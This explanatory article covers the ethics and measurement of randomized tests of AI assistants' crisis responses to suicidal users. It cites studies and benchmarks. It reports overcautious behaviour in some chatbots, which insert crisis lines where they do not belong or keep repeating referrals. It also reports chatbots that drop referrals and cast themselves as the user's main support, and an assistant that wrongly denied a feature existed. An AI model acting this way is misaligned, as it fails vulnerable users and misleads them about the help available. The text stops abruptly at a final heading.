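# Testing AI Crisis Responses on Real Users: Ethics and Methods

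## How do AI assistants respond to a user in crisis, and what would a test compare?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini regularly receive messages from people who are thinking about suicide, hurting themselves or in acute distress. An assistant's crisis response is everything the product does at that point, including the words of the reply, any banner or panel of helplines beside it, and any alert sent to another person. The company that offers the assistant (the deployer) writes and revises this response, often with advice from clinicians but with little evidence about what happens to the people who receive it. One way to get that evidence is to assign users at random to different responses and compare how they fare. Web companies routinely test page layouts this way, and medical researchers test treatments this way under much stricter rules. Whether a deployer may run such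 a test on people who may be suicidal, and under whose rules, is disputed in research ethics, law and product design.

### How many people are involved

The most useful public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. From those data, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT.

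The user base has grown since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people. OpenAI later passed a billion users, but CTV News reported that this count covers all of its AI products, so it is a poor base for the 0.15% estimate. The 0.15% may also have changed, since OpenAI warned when publishing it that it could change materially as its methods improved.

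These conversations are hard to detect and count, partly because they are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose detection software catches 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 are at risk. The software flags 1,350 of them, along with nearly 10,000 people who are not at risk, so about seven in eight alarms are false. These error rates are invented, but whenever few users are at risk, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. This affects any test, because its participants are the people the software flags.

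### What a deployer can change

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of company practice. It is a primer for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with 145 partner organisations from industry, universities, the media and civil society. It began as background reading for a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices on 5–6 March 2026, where more than 50 people met, including company staff, clinicians, researchers and people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The primer divides the problem into three layers: the model and its training, the product the user sees, and the policies that govern human and automated review. A deployer can change the crisis response at any of these layers.

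An assistant first detects signs of risk with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Its designers decide how sensitive it is and whether it considers one message, a whole conversation, several sessions or the account's history. How much it considers matters because, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that safeguards can weaken over a long conversation.

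The deployer can also change which model answers. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI was starting to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which OpenAI said apply safety guidelines more consistently.

A 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, which the primer draws on, divides a good written reply into five behaviours: acknowledging the risk openly, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a specific service, and inviting them to keep talking. A deployer can include or omit each behaviour and vary its wording. The sample replies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected range from a curt refusal with one web link to a long message with several helplines and a suggestion to call a friend.

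An assistant may show a panel next to its reply. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, a short message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in" leads to local helplines that the user can reach with one click. A partner organisation, ThroughLine, supplies the listings. OpenAI does not send the conversation to the helpline or monitor what the person says there. This protects privacy, but it also means the company cannot tell from a click alone whether the person spoke to anyone.

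Many people will not call a crisis helpline. Some of those whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital, and others may not know that such services exist. The deployer therefore has to decide what the assistant does when a user refuses to call. It can repeat the number, end the conversation or keep talking. It can also try a barrier reduction intervention, a short exchange that asks why the person would not use a crisis service and responds to that reason. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* includes among the field's unsolved problems how to design a handoff for people who do not want one and would rather talk to the AI.

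A handoff brings in another human being. The most elaborate one in ChatGPT is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May. It works in this order:

1. An adult user names another adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring later picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
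3. Trained staff review the case. OpenAI's aim is to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason and a request to check in. It contains no part of the chat.

The feature helps only people who have set it up, and NPR's reporter, who uses ChatGPT, had never received a prompt to do so. When a colleague opened a new account and asked about the feature by voice, the assistant at first replied that it saw no such feature. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. For teenagers, the equivalent is an alert to a linked parent. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

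Companies assemble these parts differently. Saltz and Leibowicz compared what six of them had made public by February 2026.

| Company | Documented response to suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | A classifier triggers a crisis banner; automated audits look for replies that agree with a user's hopeless thoughts |
| DeepSeek | No published policy on the subject |
| Google (Gemini) | A prompt that scores as probable self-harm brings up crisis resources, and the conversation does not continue |
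| Meta (Llama) | A separate safety model labels self-harm content; outside developers choose whether to block it or show a banner |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathetic replies, directions to hotlines and professional care, and "grounding" exercises, such as naming five things one can see |
| xAI (Grok) | Rules against promoting self-harm; crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent |

These entries describe documents at one point in time, and products change quickly. But the Google and OpenAI entries clearly differ on what an assistant should do for someone in danger. Under one policy, the assistant ends the conversation and refers the user elsewhere, while under the other it keeps talking. Each company presumably thinks its own approach is safer.

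### How a randomized test works

A much smaller disagreement, over how to word a referral (a recommendation to contact a service outside the conversation), makes an easier example. Suppose a deployer has two wordings. Wording A gives a helpline's number. Wording B gives the same number and adds that a trained listener will answer and that callers need not give their name. Each time the classifier flags a new user, the software picks A or B at random, with equal probability. The helpline has agreed to report how many people from each group got in touch.

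This is an A/B test, a product experiment that randomly assigns users to two or more versions and compares the outcomes. Each version is called an arm. If users already get wording A, it is the control arm, the baseline against which the deployer judges the new version. A control arm can also receive no intervention, but the method doesn't require that, and in a crisis test the natural control is the current response.

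A randomized controlled trial also assigns participants at random, but it usually follows practices from medicine. The researchers fix the question, the main outcome and the number of participants before they begin, and a review board examines the plan. Participants normally give consent, and the researchers are supposed to publish whatever they find. An ordinary A/B test may follow none of these practices. It often measures something immediate, like a click, and most people in it never learn that it took place.

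Random assignment guards against confounding, which occurs when some other factor influences both which response people get and what happens to them afterwards, so that its effect is mistaken for the effect of the response. Suppose a study compared ChatGPT users who set up Trusted Contact with users who did not. The enrolled users might well do better even if the feature were useless, because to enrol they needed somebody they trusted. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. Such people may be the least likely to name a contact and the most likely to come to harm. With enough users, random assignment puts roughly equal proportions of isolated people in both arms, and it also balances traits that nobody thought to record.

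A result can be hard to interpret without a control arm. In October 2026 the Chinese news site ifeng carried a Reuters story on OpenAI's first report about teenage users (凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026)). In conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, nearly half of the teenagers paused or left within five minutes, which OpenAI offered as a sign that its measures were working. The measures may have been working, but some of those teenagers would have stopped in those five minutes anyway, and we can't tell from the figure how many. Researchers could estimate that number with a control arm of teenagers who had been chatting just as long but were randomly assigned no reminder.

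Excluding people from the analysis after random assignment can bias the comparison. Suppose the deployer with two wordings enrols 5,000 users in each arm. In arm A, 350 people contact the helpline (7%), and in arm B, 300 do (6%). Wording B is longer, and 1,000 people in that arm close the app before they finish reading, compared with 200 in arm A. None of these people contacts the helpline. An analyst might exclude them on the grounds that they never received the full message. The rates would then be 7.3% for A (350 of 4,800) and 7.5% for B (300 of 4,000). Wording B would appear better only because the analyst excluded the people who left early, most of whom were in arm B.

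Intention-to-treat analysis rules this out because it counts all participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they read, used or finished what they received. The result therefore stays at 7% against 6%. This is also the more useful result for a deployer, since a wording sent to everyone also reaches people who stop reading.

### Scripts, logs and real assignment

Companies and their critics already "test" crisis responses without random assignment. Much of the argument over whether testing is acceptable is confused because the word covers three activities with very different risks.

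In a scripted test, researchers send prepared messages, or have software play a user, and grade the replies, so no one is in distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that after the launch ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. Scripted tests can expose dangerous replies without endangering anyone, so a deployer has good reason to run them first, but they cannot show how a reply affects a person. Their results can also misrepresent the product. The institute's new test accounts produced no alerts to parents, while accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did. In a story carried by ifeng, OpenAI objected that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls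 were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough.

Log analysis uses records of real conversations, but the analyst does not decide who gets which response. OpenAI's best-known result comes from this method. After updating its default model in autumn 2025, the company estimated that self-harm replies falling short of its rules had become 65% less frequent. This is decent evidence that the replies changed as OpenAI intended, but it measures only protocol compliance, meaning whether the assistant did what its rules require. It does not measure whether users were better off. Even a before-and-after comparison of users' wellbeing could not have isolated the effect of the model update, because around the same time OpenAI also widened access to hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations and introduced break reminders.

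The dispute is about assigning real users to different responses. Only this method uses chance to decide what a person in crisis sees, which makes the results valuable as evidence but is also why people object to it on moral grounds.

No maker of a general-purpose assistant appears to have published such a test of crisis responses. Researchers have studied related services. An article from the Social Science Research Council cites an experiment with AI-revised messages on the peer-support app TalkLife and a randomized test of a way to get more people to use crisis resources. The assistant makers have published compliance rates, clinicians' ratings and counts of users. Participants at the March workshop broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics, and the Partnership on AI still lists "evaluating outcomes that actually matter"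 as an open challenge.

None of this proves that the tests do not happen, since a deployer can run an A/B test without announcing it. Deployers also already have much of what they need to run one. The institute found that OpenAI introduced its teen mode gradually, so for a time some teenagers had the new safeguards and others did not. This would have been a randomized test if OpenAI had chosen at random who got the safeguards first and then compared the two groups. No public source appears to show whether it did either.

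## Do experts know which response is best?

Randomly choosing who gets a new safeguard is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it works. Medical ethicists call this uncertainty equipoise, and they have argued for half a century about who has to be uncertain.

### From the doctor's doubt to the profession's

The legal scholar Charles Fried argued in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation* that the individual doctor owes each patient the best treatment she knows of. If she thinks treatment B is better than treatment A, she can't choose between them by flipping a coin, because half the time the patient would get the treatment she thinks is worse. In *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), Paul Miller and Charles Weijer write that under Fried's rule a doctor may offer a patient a place in a randomized trial only when she is "genuinely uncertain as to the preferred treatment".

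Few trials could meet this demand for long. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that it requires the evidence for A and B, including hunches, to balance exactly. Researchers usually propose a trial because something has already made B look promising, so they may have a preference before the first patient enrols. Early results then move the evidence further from balance. Every pair of patients counts equally in the final statistics, so a researcher who feels uneasy about enrolling people near the end of a trial should logically have felt uneasy after the first pair. In practice, one trial of breast cancer treatments closed for lack of patients, and its investigators attributed much of the difficulty to their own preferences between the treatments.

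Freedman's replacement, clinical equipoise, depends on uncertainty within the profession rather than in the individual doctor. It requires that expert clinicians honestly disagree, or be about to disagree, over which treatment is better for a defined group of patients, and that the trial be good enough that a successful result could be expected to settle the disagreement. A doctor who firmly prefers B may take part as long as she accepts that competent colleagues prefer A, even if she would want B for her own family. Freedman took the justification from Fried himself, who had written that good medicine is the product of professional consensus. A medical licence certifies that a doctor has mastered what the profession has validated, which doesn't include her hunches.

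Web companies often run an A/B test because a product team can't agree on which version is better. Freedman's standard requires doubt among competent clinicians, whatever the team believes. A designer who is certain that a new crisis message is better may still test it if competent clinicians doubt it, but a team that has no idea whether to show a helpline may not test the question if clinicians already know the answer.

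Who the experts are is less clear, because chatbot crisis response is not an established profession. The relevant knowledge has to come from clinicians who treat suicidal patients, people who run crisis lines, and researchers in suicide prevention. Freedman's argument implies that even in a field this young, missing evidence is not enough to justify a trial, and each arm needs some competent defenders. His example is Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy whose supporters pressed for trials. He thought such a trial unethical because no part of the expert community supported the treatment.

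### The objection that research is not treatment

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject the whole approach. In *A critique of clinical equipoise*, they argue that the ethics of research and the ethics of therapy are fundamentally different. A doctor treats a patient for that patient's sake, while a researcher studies groups of people to learn something general. In their view, Freedman mistakenly applied the doctor's duty to research. In *Clinical equipoise and the incoherence of research ethics*, they add that his doctrine confuses a sound rule of method, that a trial should start from an honest hypothesis of no difference between treatments, with a doubtful moral rule about which treatments researchers may assign people to. They would ask instead whether a study exploits its participants, and whether its risks are limited and worth taking for the knowledge it yields.

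The two standards differ on placebo studies. Suppose effective hay fever pills already exist, and researchers want to compare a new one with a placebo for a week. No expert thinks a placebo works as well as the existing pills, so clinical equipoise forbids the study. Miller and Brody's standard could allow it if the volunteers understand that their symptoms may go untreated for that week.

Defenders of equipoise reply that people still need competent care when they enter a trial. In *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (2017), Spencer Hey, Alex London and Charles Weijer argue that no better framework exists for justifying patients' participation, while Annette Rid and Franklin Miller argue that research ethics need not match the norms of clinical practice. *Equipoise and the Ethical Justification of RCTs*, a response to the paper, agrees that trials need some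 criterion but doubts that equipoise can reliably separate justified trials from unjustified ones.

The argument about competent care seems to apply to a user in crisis as much as to a patient. Miller and Brody's objection looks even stronger at first for an AI assistant than for a hospital, because a deployer has no doctor's duty to the user. But the user has not volunteered for research either. A person who types that they want to die is looking for a response, and the test determines which one they get.

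The disagreement also matters less as the possible harm grows. A week of sneezing is a limited risk, but it is hard to call the risk limited when suicidal people get a reply that experts agree is worse. A board following Miller and Brody would therefore have good reason to reject most of the tests that Freedman would reject. Freedman's conditions are easier to apply here because outsiders can check whether experts disagree.

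### What chatbots do when the user refuses

The best recent evidence on where practice is settled comes from a scripted test by Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), reported in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Software played a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion to talk to someone else, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." After ten refusals, or after the first reply without such a suggestion, the simulated user changed the subject to medieval history. The researchers ran 2,550 of these conversations in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. A third opened with a passive wish to be dead, a third with active thoughts of suicide, and a third with an intention to act.

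The 17 chatbots responded to the first disclosure in nearly the same way. Every conversation contained a referral, which came in the first reply 99.7% of the time, and almost all first referrals named a specific service. Their responses to refusals varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal (it continued through an average of 0.01 refusals), while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of a possible 10. Eight of the chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

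Chatbots differ in how often they refuse and in what they do after refusing. For five chatbots that span the range, the figures give the share of replies after a refusal in which the chatbot did each thing.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about barriers to seeking it | Asked about the user's safety | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
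| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.4% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 100% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 12.2% | 79.9% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral but asked about safety in every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral and hardly ever asked about safety. A trained helper would probably next ask what was keeping the user from seeking outside help, but the chatbots asked this in only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged it.

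This behaviour also changes from one release to the next. Nepal and colleagues compared two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five. In OpenAI's two lines, persistence fell by about half. The study can't show whether anyone intended the change.

The researchers tested the models through APIs, without the instructions, banners and helpline panels that a consumer app may add. The figure for Claude therefore describes only the model's text, not the whole crisis response. A real person might also have softened or given a reason, but the simulated user never did.

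The seventeen products may differ because their makers gave the matter little thought, so this spread does not by itself prove that experts disagree. The conclusions of Nepal and colleagues are better evidence, since three of the four work in a university psychiatry department. They found it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they were also dissatisfied with repetition, because the most persistent chatbot rarely asked about safety. They called the right response to a refusal an open question that needs input from those affected and experimental evidence on whether people go on to seek help.

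### Keep talking, or hand over to people?

Some experts think that responding with only a referral is part of the problem. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that companies use templated referrals to limit their own liability. They give the example of a teenager who describes their distress for the first time and gets a standard helpline message. The teenager may take it as a dismissal and not try again. Other users may already have had a bad experience with a crisis line, or have nobody else to talk to at the time.

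Their alternative is the community helper, such as a teacher, religious leader or peer with some training in recognising a crisis. The helper asks directly about risk, stays with the person and works out a next step the person is willing to take. An assistant in this role might help someone rehearse a call to a crisis line or find a local support group. The proposal is an argument by analogy and reports no trial of such an assistant. Several of its authors worked for Microsoft, which makes chatbots, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

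Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, describe a chatbot's withdrawal from the conversation as a hazard in itself. They asked 43 clinicians and trainees to play fictional clients who revealed one risk factor after another to a chatbot, and to grade its replies. Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the person to keep talking about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on, and in the case the researchers modelled, the chatbot was only 16% as likely to offer one after seven turns as at the start. They cite clinical research which found that asking people about suicide does not put the idea in their heads and may reduce suicidal thoughts.

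They tested only one open model, though. In the study by Nepal and colleagues a year later, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after a user refused a referral. The two studies used different definitions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most current chatbots seem to have the opposite tendency, which is to keep talking with the user and drop the referral.

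Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) make a different complaint in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. They gave four models scenes from prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient deliberately stays with a traumatic memory until it becomes less distressing. The models kept interrupting with reassurance, and in 274 flagged cases they inserted crisis lines or emergency services where these did not belong. All but two of those cases came from three of the models, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. Other AI models did the grading, and they agreed poorly on what counted as therapeutically appropriate. The scenes also differ greatly from an ordinary chat with someone who says they want to die. The study gives good reason to think a referral can be out of place in a therapy exercise, but not much support for calling it wrong after someone discloses suicidal intent.

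The case for a prompt handoff starts with the fact that an assistant cannot sit with someone, take away their pills or go with them to a hospital. Gatekeeper training teaches laypeople to respond to a suicidal person by connecting them with others who can help, rather than by becoming their main support. In Question, Persuade, Refer, a widely known version, the helper asks about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and connects them to it.

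Nepal and colleagues found signs of this in the chatbots. Across the 17, those that stopped recommending outside help sooner also presented themselves as the user's support more often, a strong correlation (−0.80). They also describe what psychologists call help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. If so, an assistant that accepts the first "no" is most likely to drop the suggestion with the users in most danger. Advocates of handoff can add that a longer conversation relies on safeguards that may weaken as it goes on.

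The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Kaveladze and colleagues want assistants to say that trained human supporters are more reliable, and to recommend emergency care when it is needed, even if the user objects. Gatekeeper trainers want persuasion, which requires some conversation. They disagree about how long an assistant should keep talking to someone who refuses a referral but is not in immediate danger, and how hard it should press. Both sides argue mainly from work with human helpers, and neither can cite a study of what happens to users afterwards. This is close to the honest disagreement that Freedman described.

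### Help that did harm

One might think that an extra offer of help can at worst do nothing. Then experts would have little to disagree about, and a deployer could simply add the offer for everybody. A large American trial gives a reason to doubt this. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, studied outpatients in four health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. They randomly assigned 18,882 people to three arms:

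- **Usual care** left patients with the services they already had.
- **Care management** added regular messages from a care manager, who assessed the patient's risk and encouraged follow-up treatment.
- **Skills training** added an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, with a coach who sent encouraging messages.

Dialectical behaviour therapy is a structured programme of individual and group sessions. It had reduced repeated self-harm in earlier trials with volunteers, and the four skills (two kinds of mindfulness, paced breathing and acting against an emotional urge) sound harmless.

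Over the next 18 months, 540 people harmed themselves, 45 of them fatally. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) gives the rates as 3.1% in usual care, 3.3% in care management and 3.9% in skills training. The trial compared each program with usual care using a hazard ratio, which measures how fast events occur in one group relative to another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for care management was 1.07 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.37), so the data are compatible with modest benefit or modest harm. The ratio for skills training was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64), and roughly eight more people in every thousand harmed themselves when clinicians offered them the training than in usual care.

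That interval only just excludes 1, and some of the difference could come from how self-harm was recorded. A patient in touch with a coach might be more likely to go to a doctor after self-harm, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. The researchers had planned for this and looked separately at self-harm that led to hospital or death, which is harder to miss. The ratio for those cases was also above 1, at 1.34, but there were fewer events and the interval (0.94 to 1.91) included 1, so the result is inconclusive.

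The Collaboratory reports that in both programmes the risk was highest among people who started and left within three months, and lowest among those who turned the offer down. To explain how breathing exercises could hurt people, Simon and colleagues suggested that some patients may have found the limited programme disappointing and "become more discouraged", as quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because only the offer was randomised. Patients decided how long to stay, and someone whose condition is getting worse may drop out for that reason.

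The programme also left out much of the therapy it came from. In *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, slides from a talk on the trial, Simon and Shortreed (2021) list what was missing, including the group sessions and most of the intensity. Only 39% of those offered the course engaged with it, and about 2% were still engaged after nine months. Simon and Shortreed ask "Did we skip a step?" between trials with a few hundred motivated volunteers and an offer to tens of thousands of patients. In an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggested that the delivery of the programmes may have failed, rather than the therapies behind them.

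That distinction offers a deployer little reassurance, because an assistant's crisis response is also a short, inexpensive, text-based offer that goes to everyone who meets a threshold. Simon told the Collaboratory that outreach without real-time feedback gives no way to know how the patient is taking the message, and that a team should not keep contacting someone who finds it unhelpful. An assistant, by contrast, gets this feedback in the user's next message, but the Gemini results show that a chatbot can get it ten times and still repeat the referral.

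Smaller trials have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts* found that a web-based programme reduced suicidal thoughts slightly more than the control condition. An Australian trial of online self-help, *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*, found no benefit on a similar measure. In that trial, a suicide crisis helpline telephoned 59 of 207 people in the programme after they scored as high risk, compared with 37 of 211 in the control group, although the two groups had almost the same number of suicide attempts. A clinician who has read these trials could reasonably expect a new online intervention to help, do nothing or do some harm.

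### Four comparisons

Freedman's conditions give different answers for different tests, even when the tests look alike to the engineers who would build them.

A deployer could not cite expert disagreement to justify showing a crisis number to half of the users who disclose suicidal thoughts and nothing to the other half. None of the critics of the templated referral discussed here wants to hide the number; they want a better conversation around it. All 17 chatbots gave a referral, and California law already requires companion chatbots to do so. There may be no proof that showing a number in a chat window prevents suicides, but that doesn't mean experts favour withholding it.

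Most of the people whom detection software flags may be in no danger, and a crisis line number may be intrusive for someone working through a traumatic memory. Experts could well disagree about what to show users known to be safe. But the software cannot distinguish those users from the suicidal users it also flags, so a trial arm without the number would withhold it from some people who need it.

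A trial can be acceptable if both arms show the number and one adds a barrier reduction exchange about why the person would not call. Gatekeeper training gives grounds to expect a benefit from the exchange. The Simon trial gives grounds for doubt, as does a review, cited by Nepal and colleagues, which found that programmes to promote help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. Users who get the number alone lose nothing that experts agree they should have. If trials on other platforms persuade the field that barrier reduction works, the arm with the number alone will no longer be acceptable. The deployer also has to measure something that could change a sceptic's mind, and a count of clicks on the number probably wouldn't.

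Nepal and colleagues left open what an assistant should do after a user refuses a referral, and a test could compare dropping the referral with asking why the user refused. Whether that test is acceptable depends on what "dropping" means. Few people would defend having the assistant simply change the subject. More would defend having it stop mentioning the helpline but keep listening and asking whether the person is safe, since this respects the refusal and keeps the person in contact. Nepal and colleagues would still find this second version hard to justify, so a review board should hear from clinicians who would defend it, and not just from a company whose product already works that way. The test should exclude users who say they are about to act, since even Kaveladze and colleagues would have the assistant press for emergency care in those cases.

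The last test compares the assistant's usual manner with a warmer persona, and the deployer will keep whichever brings more users back the following week. Experts might well disagree about whether warmth helps a suicidal person, so the test may meet Freedman's requirement of expert disagreement. It fails because its result couldn't settle that disagreement. A user who comes back every night may be getting support through a bad month or may have stopped talking to anyone else, and the retention figure would be the same. Miller and Brody would have a separate reason to object, since people in crisis would bear a risk to answer a mainly commercial question. The same two personas could be tested acceptably if the deployer measured contact with other people or later suicidal thoughts, and if clinicians disagreed about which persona would do better.

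## What should be measured beyond whether the assistant followed its protocol?

A trial can settle a disagreement over crisis responses only if it measures what happens to the people who receive them. Most published figures measure protocol compliance instead, because text is easy to collect and grade.

### How researchers grade a reply

VERA-MH is an open-source safety test from Spring Health, a mental health company. One language model plays a person who may be suicidal, following one of 100 personas that differ in suicide risk, age, isolation and willingness to disclose. The chatbot under test answers for up to 30 turns. Another language model, the judge, then reads the conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about what the chatbot did wrong.

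*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) groups these questions into five areas: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the person to human care, talked supportively and respected the limits of an AI. In each area, the judge checks for the most serious faults first, and the first one it finds sets the rating at "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". The rating is "best practice" only if the judge finds no fault.

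Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked the judge in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* by having six clinicians grade 90 simulated conversations with an earlier version of the test, with three clinicians grading each conversation. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, though all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the same rubric. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four models tested as judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians had put in the worst category.

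The other large benchmark, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 items, weighted by importance, and three judge models vote on every item. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Models rarely moralised or wrote anything harmful, but the median model met only 46.0% of the criteria for de-escalation.

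Their most quoted result will probably be that models recognise a crisis better than they act on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one checklist action for connecting the person to help. Most of these failures were incomplete or generic advice, since 94.5% of the 200 the researchers examined still offered some route to human help. A more worrying fault, which a deployer would want to find before any real user does, was that one model returned no text at all in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating user but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

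Neither VERA-MH nor DistressBench can show that a better score helps anyone. Bentley and colleagues write that they do not yet know whether their results carry over to user outcomes, and Rein and colleagues do not claim that scores correlate with real-world harm. VERA-MH grades only the reply text, not pop-ups or handoffs to people. In DistressBench, longer replies tend to score higher because they have more chances to satisfy an item. The leading model's median reply was 747 words, which someone in acute distress may not read, and the model fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length.

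Judging a trial by rubric scores is also circular, because a rubric records what experts currently believe a good reply contains, and a trial is worth running only where experts disagree or may be wrong. Such a rubric might well have given high marks to the skills training in the Simon trial, yet self-harm was more common among patients offered the training than among those given usual care.

### From the reply to the outcome

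Between a referral on a screen and a death that does not happen lie several steps, and people drop out at each one.

| Step | Who holds the data | How soon | How common | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral shown | Deployer | At once | Nearly every clear disclosure | Leaves out users whose distress the software misses |
| Referral noticed | Only the user | Minutes, if someone asks | Unknown | Time on screen does not prove reading |
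| Referral clicked | Deployer | Seconds | Depends heavily on the design | Some click by accident; others dial by hand |
| Service reached | Crisis line | Minutes | Usually rarer than clicks | Includes people who hang up in the queue |
| Conversation held | Crisis line | Within hours | Rarer still | Includes bad conversations |
| Distress reduced | User | Minutes to a day | Common among callers who answer | Distress often eases without help |
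| Later suicidal thoughts | User | Days to weeks | About 4 in 10 suicidal callers within weeks | People may hide them or not reply |
| Attempt | User, hospitals, insurers | Weeks to months | About 3 in 100 high-risk outpatients over 18 months, including other self-harm | Many attempts never reach a hospital |
| Death | Coroners and death registries | Months to years | About 2 in 1,000 of the same outpatients | Too few for most comparisons |

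The figure for later suicidal thoughts comes from interviews with crisis-line callers, reported in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025). The last two figures are from the Simon trial, and rates among an assistant's users may be quite different.

The deployer's own records usually show whether a user clicked on a link to a crisis line, but not what happened afterwards. Finding out whether the user called or received care depends on the crisis line, on health records or on the user's willingness to answer questions. A user who completes one step may not complete the next. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues, in *National suicide prevention lifeline*, interviewed callers whom crisis-line counsellors had referred to mental health care, and only about half had used any. A reply can also help someone who never completes these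 steps, such as a user who gives their pills to a neighbour or wakes a sister, and counts of clicks or calls will miss this.

Even complete death records can mislead. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), describes a study that matched users of a Hong Kong helpline for older people with coroners' records. Men who had used the helpline died by suicide at a rate of 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 among older men in general, probably because the helpline attracts people who are already at high risk. By contrast, Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) quotes a suicide prevention official on a study that associated contacts with 988, the American crisis line, with fewer suicides among young people. That result is encouraging for crisis lines, but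 it doesn't show a deployer which of two AI replies leads more people to contact a crisis line.

### More clicks, fewer conversations

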